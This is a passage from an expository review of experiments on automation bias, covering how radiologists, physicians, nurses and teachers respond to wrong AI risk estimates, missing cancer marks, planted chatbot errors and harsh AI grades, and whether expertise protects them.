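False alarms would be common in practice. Kim and colleagues consider a population in which 2% of people have an aneurysm, and an AI that detects 91.2% of those cases and correctly clears 83.5% of everyone else. The AI would raise a false alarm on about 16% of all scans, and only about one in ten of its alarms would be real (they say one in nine, but their figures give one in ten). A specialist who can confidently dismiss false alarms would save many patients from unnecessary scans and worry.

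### Wrong risk estimates for trainees

The third experiment compared trainee radiologists at different stages, using written descriptions instead of images. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 radiology residents. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging.

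The researchers used ChatGPT to write 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, which two radiologists checked and edited. Five cases were benign, five uncertain and five malignant. Each case had two AI estimates of cancer risk, one that fitted the case and one that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Every resident saw each case once, some with the right estimate and some with the wrong one. For each one, they chose a BI-RADS category and a next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

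| Correct answers | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Next step, early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Next step, advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| BI-RADS category, early-stage residents | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| BI-RADS category, advanced residents | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Next step for malignant cases, early-stage residents | 92% | 48% |
| Next step for malignant cases, advanced residents | 88% | 96% |

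For the BI-RADS rows, an answer counted as correct if it fell in the right group (1–2, 3, or 4–5). Wrong estimates lowered early-stage residents' accuracy in choosing the next step by 32 points and advanced residents' by about one. The difference was largest for the malignant cases, where a wrong estimate made the cancer look less likely than it was. In these cases, early-stage residents chose the right step in 23 of 25 answers when the estimate was right and 12 of 25 when it was wrong.

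Some residents interpreted the case correctly but lacked the confidence to act on their interpretation, and followed the computer instead. When the AI's estimate was wrong but residents had chosen the right BI-RADS category, they still chose a next step that followed the AI's mistake 19.4% of the time. The reverse, a wrong category with the right next step, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.

The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents' median rating fell from 5 for right estimates to 1 for wrong ones, while early-stage residents' fell only from 4 to 3. The early-stage residents also doubted the wrong estimates, but less strongly, and their doubts often did not change their decisions. Students in the cockpit experiment similarly followed an aid they considered unreliable.

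Every case in the experiment came with an AI estimate, so the 32-point gap combines the help from right estimates with the harm from wrong ones. Early-stage residents were also less accurate than advanced ones even when the estimate was right, which suggests a difference in skill unrelated to the AI. The advanced residents had both more years of training and a completed breast-imaging placement, so we can't tell from the results which of these protected them.

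The cases were fictional, so the correct answers were those two radiologists agreed on, with no biopsy or later outcome to confirm them. The residents answered an online form unsupervised and could have looked things up. More importantly, they read descriptions of the imaging findings, so they did not have to find anything on a scan.

Trainees may also change their minds less when they already have their own answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging read real mammograms alone, then reread them four weeks later with a commercial AI and their first answers in front of them. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. Among findings that experts rated 4 or 5, the share that the residents also rated 4 or 5 rose from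 72.0% to 82.3%. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's output, so the study is a better guide to ordinary use than to what happens when the AI is wrong. No group reread the images without AI, so some of the improvement could come from a second look.

### Cancers the computer left unmarked

Most of the evidence in these experiments that experience protects people comes from cases where the computer showed them a wrong result. Computers can also fail to flag an abnormality. Kim and colleagues did not test aneurysms that the AI had missed, but many of the readers in their study assumed that a commercial product must be designed to catch nearly everything, and worried little about what it might overlook.

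Radiologists faced this problem well before modern AI. Older software called computer-aided detection, or CAD, marked areas of a mammogram that might contain cancer, but a person, known as a reader, still decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. One such program averaged about two marks per case, so readers were used to dismissing marks on healthy tissue.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) deliberately chose many cancers that the CAD program had missed. Twenty readers used the program's marks to judge 60 cases, 30 with cancer and 30 without. They missed so many cancers that the researchers then showed the same cases, without marks, to 19 other readers. Both groups worked in breast screening and included radiologists and specially trained radiographers.

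| Correct decisions | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the computer recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. They also correctly cleared more of the unmarked healthy cases. Both differences are consistent with readers taking the absence of marks as a sign that nothing was wrong.

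Six senior readers reviewed the cancers afterwards, and the researchers concluded that six of the 30 were probably undetectable on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the computer and 54% without it.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Readers with the computer also did nine points worse on cancers that it marked correctly. That difference was not statistically significant, but if it arose because those readers were weaker, the computer's missing marks account for closer to 16 points than 25. Formal qualifications don't explain the gap, since 12 of the 20 readers with the computer were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

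Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a missing mark could mislead a reader in two ways. The reader may stop searching too soon, or may notice something ambiguous and decide it is harmless because the computer did not mark it. In the second case, the reader uses the program for diagnosis, which its designers did not intend. Readers had instructions to examine the films normally before looking at the computer's output, which should have limited both problems but evidently did not prevent them.

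The readers had reason to trust the program. All of them had used it in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two cancers that the program left unmarked. The new set contained nine, and nobody told the readers that the program would perform worse. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before.

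Patient Care, a medical news outlet, reported similar results from another comparison of reading with and without CAD. Of the cancers CAD left unmarked, doctors found 37.4% without it and 30.1% with it. Of the cancers it marked, they found 82.7% without it and 83.1% with it. Correct marks helped so little that, at these rates, CAD would have to mark about 95% of cancers for doctors to find more with it than without it.

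Modern AI can have the same effect on readers with long experience. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the National Health Service breast screening programme in England, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

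This comparison avoids the main weakness of the CAD experiment because the same people read the same cases with and without AI. Although the unaided reading always came first, practice should have improved the second reading, but the readers did worse. However, the set contained far more AI mistakes than a screening clinic would normally see.

The eye tracking only partly supports the idea that readers searched less. For the cancers the AI missed, readers paused to look at a point on the image 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. This fall of about 6% seems small beside the 32-point fall in detection. Readers may have skipped the important areas in particular, or looked at them and dismissed what they saw.

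The same readers correctly cleared more of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked when they used the AI (a median of 39%) than when they read without it (21%). In an editorial reported in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser contrasts the readers' good judgement about false alarms with their vulnerability to missed cancers.

But the readers still recalled most of the healthy women in these cases, with or without the AI, so the computer's errors were not obvious ones that experts easily dismissed. The AI's marks may even have reassured them. The system marked any area with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case with three marks, which scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall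 without the AI, but only two did so with it. They could have taken a low score to mean that the AI rated the area only mildly suspicious.

This would fit another eye-tracking study of mammogram readers. Gommers, one of its researchers, told the medical news site DOTmed that low AI scores appeared to reassure readers and let them move through normal cases faster, while high scores led them to look more closely. This reassurance saves time when the AI is right, but when the AI wrongly gives a low score, it shortens a search that might have found the cancer.

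### Weaker and stronger readers

These experiments show that experienced readers miss unmarked cancers, but not whether experts are affected more than novices. The earlier CAD trial allows a better comparison because 50 readers of varying ability each judged 180 cases both with and without the computer. It found no significant average effect and no sign that able and less able readers responded differently. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the data to see whether opposite effects had cancelled out.

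The study measured readers' skill directly instead of using their years in the job. A reader's score was the proportion of cancers they recalled without the computer, minus the proportion of healthy cases they recalled. Someone who recalled 80% of cancers and 20% of healthy cases would score 0.6, while someone who recalled cases at random would score about zero. Actual scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The difficulty of each cancer was the proportion of readers who missed it without the computer.

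The researchers then estimated how likely a reader of skill *s* was to recall a cancer of difficulty *d* in each condition:

Effect of the computer = P(recall with marks, given *d* and *s*) − P(recall without marks, given *d* and *s*)

A positive result means that the computer helped. The estimates varied with the readers' skill and the difficulty of the cancers, so the researchers used the estimates to group the readers and the cancers, then went back to the readers' actual decisions.

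| | Recalled without the computer | Change with the computer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 weaker readers, 45 easier cancers | 89.8% | +1.6 points | +0.3 to +2.8 |
| 6 best readers, 15 harder cancers | 40.4% | −14.5 points | −25.7 to −3.4 |

With this loss, the best readers would find about 26% of the harder cancers instead of 40%, slightly less than the 29% that the other readers found without help. The program correctly marked only 4 of the 15 harder cancers, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones.

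The weaker readers' gain was small, but it applied to more decisions than the best readers' loss. Across 44 readers and 45 cancers, an increase of 1.6 points is about 32 more correct recalls, while the best readers made about 13 fewer on the harder cancers. An average across all readers can therefore look neutral or slightly positive even when the most skilled readers get worse at the cases where a clinic most needs them.

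This evidence is suggestive but has weaknesses. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects appeared, which tends to exaggerate differences, and the largest effect is based on six people. They also found no significant effect when they looked only at cancers that the computer had failed to mark correctly, even though missing marks are the most natural explanation for the harm.

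Regression to the mean may also have contributed, as it did in the chest X-ray study by Yu and colleagues, because the six best readers were identified partly by their unaided readings of these same cancers. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with the proportion of cancers they found. But the p-value was .08, so the data don't rule it out. Using separate sets of cases, as Yu and colleagues did, would give a stronger test.

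### Why experts resist false alarms but miss unmarked cancers

A false alarm directs the radiologist to a particular place on the image. An expert who recognizes a loop in a blood vessel there has a reason to reject the computer's answer and can do so in seconds. A beginner may not know what the loop is, which leaves the computer's answer as the only explanation.

When the computer fails to mark a tumour, the radiologist has no mark to check and reject. To discover the mistake, they have to search the whole image as carefully as they would without the computer, even though its output makes that search seem less necessary. If they don't look at the area containing a faint tumour, they will miss it even if they have the skill to recognize it.

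Even a radiologist who sees the tumour may read too much into the missing mark, by assuming that software which is good at finding cancers in general is also good at finding this kind. Suppose a radiologist thinks a faint shadow has a 20% chance of being cancer, and the software marks 90% of cancers and 20% of harmless shadows. If the software doesn't mark the shadow, the chance of cancer falls to about 3%, and ignoring it may seem sensible. But if the software marks only 27% of cancers this faint, roughly the rate for the harder cancers in the CAD trial, the chance falls only to about 19%.

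Experts also have more correct answers to lose when the computer fails to mark a cancer. On the harder cancers in the CAD trial, the best readers found 40% alone and the others found 29%. If every reader moved on because a mark was missing, the best readers would therefore miss more cancers that they would have found alone.

The Ankara results fit this explanation, even though advanced residents were not fooled when the AI gave a cancer too low a risk, an error that resembles a missed cancer more than a false alarm. The written case had already described the abnormality, so the residents only had to judge whether the estimate matched it. Readers seem to catch a computer's mistake more easily when they can compare it with something already in view than when they have to look for the evidence.

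The mammogram ratings in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues fall somewhere in between. A wrong BI-RADS category is visible on the screen, but the categories differ by degree, and it can be hard to tell "probably harmless" from "suspicious" by looking again. That may be why even very experienced readers misrated most of the mammograms shown with a wrong category, while false alarms barely affected the specialists in the aneurysm study. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation, and it has not been tested.

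Yu and colleagues found that years of experience did not predict which of 140 radiologists gained from AI. This may be because they measured AI's overall effect on each radiologist, which combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm from false alarms and missed findings. A senior radiologist might resist more false alarms than a junior one but gain less from correct marks and lose more when a mark is missing, so these differences could largely cancel out. Experience may also matter less than the smaller experiments suggest, since they compared a few people at widely separated career stages and used unusually high error rates.

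AI can improve screening overall even when its missing marks lead readers to overlook some cancers. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two people. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers found between screening rounds, which would include some that the AI had led readers to overlook, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it).

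In the eye-tracking experiment, by contrast, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. A system that misses far fewer can improve screening overall even if radiologists rarely catch the ones it misses. But the trial's totals can't show how often a radiologist would have found those missed cancers without AI, and experience alone doesn't appear to reliably protect the women who have them.

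## Doctors and nurses advised by AI that is sometimes wrong

Doctors and nurses also use AI for work that involves no scans. A chatbot may suggest a diagnosis from a patient's history, or a program may predict that a drug will help one patient more than another. To check this advice, they have to reason through the symptoms and test results again, often with a fluent argument for the AI's answer in front of them.

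In experiments, clinicians at every level often accept wrong advice from AI. Experts may accept less of it than novices, but there is less evidence for this than in radiology, mainly because few of these experiments included both groups. AI is also now more accurate than many doctors at some diagnoses, which makes the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, more harmful.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses

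*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial run from Lahore, Pakistan, in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians recruited had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendation for each case and use their normal reference sources. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

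| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which neither group saw a planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered the rate of correct first diagnoses by about 37 percentage points in the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

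All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or more. In a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, those who also saw accuracy ratings for the advice scored 7.6 points higher, which suggests that training leaves room for improvement.

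No group worked without ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the group with planted errors did better or worse than it would have with no AI. ChatGPT helped that group overall if the physicians would have scored 65% on their own, but the errors left it worse off if they would have scored 80%.

The trial also included no novices, so it could not test whether diagnostic skill protects people from being misled. It did show that a chatbot can mislead qualified doctors even when they are free to ignore it and have taken a course on judging its output.

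### Predictions that the outcomes contradict

The Lahore physicians never learned what happened to their patients. In practice, doctors often do, and they should lose confidence in predictions that keep failing. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians.

The 105 physicians in the first experiment had an average of 13 years' experience. They imagined treating 60 fictional patients who had a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then found out whether the patient recovered.

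The labels made no difference to recovery, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

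| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

When the drug worked, the physicians' average rating for the "less sensitive" patients was almost exactly right, but they wrongly thought it worked even better for the others.

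Physicians who follow the AI's labels can produce evidence that seems to confirm them. At the average rates in the first experiment, a physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones. About 19 of the treated patients in the first group and 12 in the second recovered. A physician who remembers the number of recoveries but not the proportion will conclude that the AI was right. Only about three "highly sensitive" patients went without the drug, too few to show how such patients do untreated.

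The physicians left about ten more patients untreated in the group labeled "less sensitive" than in the other group. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the labels would also have led to about five fewer recoveries among 30 patients.

The same team had earlier given a similar task to anonymous internet users, who also treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and thought the drug worked better for them. Vinas and colleagues did not statistically compare the two samples, and only the physicians were explicitly told that the labels came from an AI. Medical training did not remove the effect, but it may have made it somewhat smaller or larger.

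The physicians also had no expertise in the disease or the drug, because both were invented. A specialist in a real disease may have a reason to doubt a prediction from the start. This task tested whether general medical training helps people judge an AI by its results.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels could have been reasonable. Doctors learn to follow established classification systems, and the instructions did not say whether this one had been validated. This is a fair defence of the early treatment decisions, but a weaker one of the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

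### Trainees and qualified clinicians assessing autism

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 clinicians at different levels of training. Eleven had completed their medical training, and ten were still medical students or trainees. The clinicians read notes on real children and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. Each clinician judged two cases alone and two with an AI that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis.

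| Correct decisions | Still in training | Training completed |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13 of 20 (65%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| With AI, suggestion right | 11 of 16 (69%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| With AI, suggestion wrong | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Trainees and qualified clinicians did about equally well alone, but when the AI was wrong, the trainees were wrong every time. This is limited evidence that expertise protects people, because it rests on ten decisions. Qualified clinicians made all four of the correct decisions. If training made no difference, four correct decisions out of ten would all be theirs about 7% of the time. Leroy and colleagues report a statistically significant interaction between training and the AI's correctness (p = .031), in a test that also uses the cases where the AI was right.

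In one of the two cases with a wrong AI suggestion, the researchers had also accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism, while the AI suggested the opposite. Three of four trainees got this case right without the AI, and neither of the two who had the AI did. Neither of the two qualified clinicians without the AI got it right, and two of the four with it did. The AI's suggestion may have led trainees to reject an answer that was printed in the notes, but these numbers are too small to tell.

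The clinicians were no less confident when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Their confidence averaged 1.40 and 1.31, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 2.

### Nurses judging good and bad advice

Nurses often act on advice about a patient before a doctor is available, but few experiments include them. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians through an online panel. Each person read 21 short fictional cases, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. The advice was right in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it from 1 to 7, and then learned whether it had been right.

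They accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16%). In 50 cases, people did not record a decision within a time limit, and these figures count those cases as rejections. Excluding them, the figures are 52% and 13%.

Trust was about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, after adjusting for other factors. People could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent before they learned the answer, but they accepted half of the bad advice. Choudhury and colleagues warn that these averages don't show that any one person recognized an error and accepted it anyway.

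Telling people about the AI's mistakes did not make them reliably harder to mislead. The first four recommendations were right, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the fifth, which was the first wrong one. The average acceptance rate for all the wrong recommendations was higher, even though participants had seen more of the AI's errors by the time they reached the later ones. This comparison is rough because the later errors may have been more plausible.

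The gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations was about 0.7 points wider among people with more than ten years' experience than among the rest. It was narrower on cases people found difficult. Both results fit the idea that people judge advice better when they know more about the problem. But they come from an exploratory analysis, and they measure trust, not whether people followed the advice, so experienced nurses might have doubted the wrong advice more and still accepted it just as often.

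The design also limits what a hospital can learn from the 50% figure. No system in use would be wrong in more than half of its recommendations, and the researchers did not measure how well the nurses would have done alone. Nurses also don't usually make formal diagnoses, so some may have accepted a recommendation because they had no alternative of their own.

### Expertise across 45 studies

The 45 clinical studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues also had mixed results. Experts followed the AI less often in only five of the ten studies that tested this, and only two studies found that they were less likely to follow wrong advice.

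Choudhury and colleagues report that in one of those two, published by Gaube and colleagues in 2021, substantial subgroups of both radiologists and less specialized physicians repeatedly followed wrong advice, so it does not show that specialists are safe.

Experts' attitudes were more consistent than their behaviour. In four of five studies, they trusted the AI less than nonexperts did or found it less helpful. Confidence may explain part of this. In two studies, clinicians who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to switch to the AI's, and in another, self-confident clinicians followed wrong advice less often. However, confidence does not always reflect skill, and doctors who are unsure may give up a correct answer.

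Counting studies this way can make the effect of expertise look weaker than it is. A study may find "no clear relationship" because it had few participants or compared people with similar skill. The review also left out studies with fewer than 30 participants. That rules out the three radiology experiments described earlier (with 27, 9 and 20 readers), in which senior readers did best against wrong advice. Very small studies are unreliable, but leaving them out removes some of the most direct comparisons of novices and experts.

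The review contains little evidence about chatbots in ordinary use. Of the 45 studies, 29 used images or video, three used large language models and two took place in real clinical settings. Only one followed how clinicians' use of AI changed over time.

### When overriding the AI adds errors

A doctor who rejects an AI's diagnosis helps the patient only if the doctor's own diagnosis is better. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, which asks questions and orders tests one step at a time. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

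Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports TechCrunch's objection that hospitals would normally send the hardest cases to specialists or to a team. The cases were also simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish any effect on patients. The study also did not test doctors working with the system.

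Its figures can still show how overriding the system might add errors. Suppose a generalist with an accuracy of 36% reviews the system's diagnoses and, like the nurses and physicians in the pilot, rejects half of the wrong ones and 16% of the right ones, replacing each with their own diagnosis. If the generalist's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, correcting wrong diagnoses adds about three percentage points of accuracy, while overriding right ones removes about nine. Accuracy falls from 83% to about 77%, even though the generalist is three times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one.

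An experiment with dermatologists found the same problem with real decisions. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing an AI's answers with links to its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

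| | AI right, physician wrong at first | AI wrong, physician right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 171 | 48 |
| Physician switched to or kept the right answer | 110 (64.3%) | 31 (64.6%) |
| Remaining decisions | 61 | 17 |

The physicians did not follow correct advice in 61 decisions and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 17. These figures imply that the AI was right in 87.5% of all 736 decisions, so the physicians would have done better by always following it. In the 219 disagreements where either the AI or the physician was right, the AI was right in 78%, and the physicians' final answers were right in 64%.

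A physician who gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one does worse than without the AI, while one who ignores right advice does no worse. Chanda and colleagues also found that the sources affected both kinds of error. When physicians thought at least one source supported a wrong AI answer, they kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support.

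Doctors can gain little even from an AI that does much better than they do. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, then a leading model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Under-reliance may not explain all of the missed benefit, because some physicians may not have known how to question the model well enough to get its best answers.

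Newer trials have found larger benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. *RareLens* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI were, on average, less accurate than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to lose accuracy when the AI was the better one.

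Doctors are sometimes right to stick to their own diagnosis. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists diagnosed cases, including rare diseases, before seeing an AI's suggestions. Keeping their first diagnosis preserved right answers more often than wrong ones, although this varied between individuals.

### Whether experts reject more good advice

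Experts are right more often than non-experts without help, so when they disagree with the AI, the AI is more likely to be wrong. They can therefore follow its advice less often without under-relying on it.

The hypothetical novice and expert from earlier are right 60% and 85% of the time when working alone. Suppose an AI that is right 90% of the time advises them, each question has two possible answers, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the AI disagrees with the novice, it is right 86% of the time. When it disagrees with the expert, it is right only 61% of the time, so the expert should need much less evidence than the novice to overrule it.

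Under-reliance is easier to see when the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. If experts switch to the AI's answer less often than novices in those cases, they are missing more of the available help. Chanda and colleagues measured this, but 43 of their 46 physicians had finished specialist training, which left only three trainees for comparison.

The autism study gives a hint that experts may resist correct AI advice too much. When the AI was right, qualified clinicians made the right decision 56% of the time, compared with 69% for trainees. Leroy and colleagues suggest that experienced clinicians may rely too heavily on their own way of seeing a case. But the gap is two decisions out of 16, and in the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists, the very experienced ones rejected correct suggestions no more often than the inexperienced ones did.

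There is also evidence that experts resist AI advice, though it includes no comparison with novices. Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on the AI overall, but more when its advice was right than when it was wrong. Jackson and colleagues point to systems in clinical use that left patients' outcomes unchanged because clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement.

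The harm from this resistance depends on how good the AI is. Jackson and colleagues quote a 2020 study of skin cancer diagnosis in which Tschandl and colleagues advised experts to ignore AI support when they were highly confident in their first diagnosis. That advice is good as long as confident experts are right more often than the AI when the two disagree. A hospital can check this by recording clinicians' first answers and their confidence before they see the AI's answer, and it would need to check again each time the system improves.

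## Teachers reviewing wrong AI grades, and whether familiarity with AI helps

In an experiment, Greek teachers corrected an unfairly harsh mark less when they believed that an AI had given it. A doctor may accept a wrong diagnosis from an AI because they don't know enough to reject it. The experiment largely ruled out that explanation for the teachers by showing them which of the student's answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark by counting.

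The experiment also suggested that teachers who are comfortable with technology may defer to AI more. In other research, people who know more about AI sometimes accept fewer of its mistakes, but they can also be more overconfident about the work they do with it.

### A wrong mark with the answer in view

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, recruited 1,339 schoolteachers with an average of about 20 years' experience. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark.

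They also randomly varied the student's work. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested 5 was too harsh. Others saw only one right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggested 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

The outcome was the grading fairness gap, which is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one in either direction:

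Grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

If the work deserves 8, a teacher who leaves the mark at 5 has a gap of 3, and one who raises it to 7 has a gap of 1.

| Average gap | Colleague's mark | AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient mark (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

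For harsh marks, the gap was 0.30 points (22%) larger when teachers thought the mark came from an AI, after adjusting for their subjects, counties and personal characteristics. Without these adjustments, the difference in averages is only 0.20 points, or about 14%. Because the labels were assigned at random, adjustment shouldn't usually change the result much, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller than 22%.

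A difference of 0.30 points would result if one more teacher in every ten left the mark at 5 instead of correcting it to 8. A difference this small would matter little for most students on a single exercise, but a school could use the same system to mark all its students' work, and a system that marks too harshly could repeat the error each time.

On average, teachers removed a little over half of the three-point error when they thought a colleague had made it and a little under half when they thought an AI had, so most of the uncorrected error had nothing to do with AI. No group marked the work without a suggested grade, so the experiment can't show how much the suggested 5 influenced teachers in general. Some teachers may also have had their own reasons for giving less than 8, such as considering the wrong answer a serious mistake.

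The label made no clear difference for lenient marks, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. An analysis that combined the two cases gives better evidence that they differ, because the AI label widened the gap significantly more for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

### Willingness to override

The study's title is about why experts miss AI's errors, but its task needed hardly any expertise. Teachers only had to notice that four out of five answers were right and that a mark of 5 out of 10 was therefore too low. The experiment mainly tests whether teachers are willing to override a mark, rather than whether they can detect a bad one.

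Some teachers may have skimmed the list. The survey had 21 questions and took a median of 7.2 minutes, and the only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed response. But careless reading alone would widen the gap equally under both labels. For the labels to differ, teachers would have to check a harsh mark from an AI less carefully than one from a colleague, or check both equally carefully but be more reluctant to change the AI's.

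Radiologists who missed an unmarked cancer had a different problem, because they first had to find it. Teachers doing ordinary marking face both problems, because they have to work out what an answer is worth and then decide whether to overrule the AI's grade. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could lead teachers either to rely more on the AI or to use their own judgement. The 22% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many AI marking errors would go uncorrected in a real school.

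### Low opinions of the AI grader

Teachers deferred to the AI even though they generally rated it lower than a colleague. After giving their mark, they rated the supposed source of the suggested 5 on ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and whether they understood the reasoning behind the mark. In the lenient case, the AI's ratings were around two points lower than the colleague's on a scale from −5 to +5.

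They were also negative about AI marking in general. Almost half (48%) used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, but their average willingness to let it grade was −1.03 on the same scale, and their average rating of whether this was ethically acceptable was −1.33. Some pointed out that an AI might lack information about a student's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. As in the cockpit experiment with students, people followed the system despite their low opinion of it.

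Megalokonomou suggests that strictness makes the AI seem more competent. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, she puts it this way: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The study's statistical analysis seems to support this. It attributes about 73% of the extra gap for harsh marks to the AI's perceived ability and 47% to its perceived responsibility. (The two add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each quality separately.)

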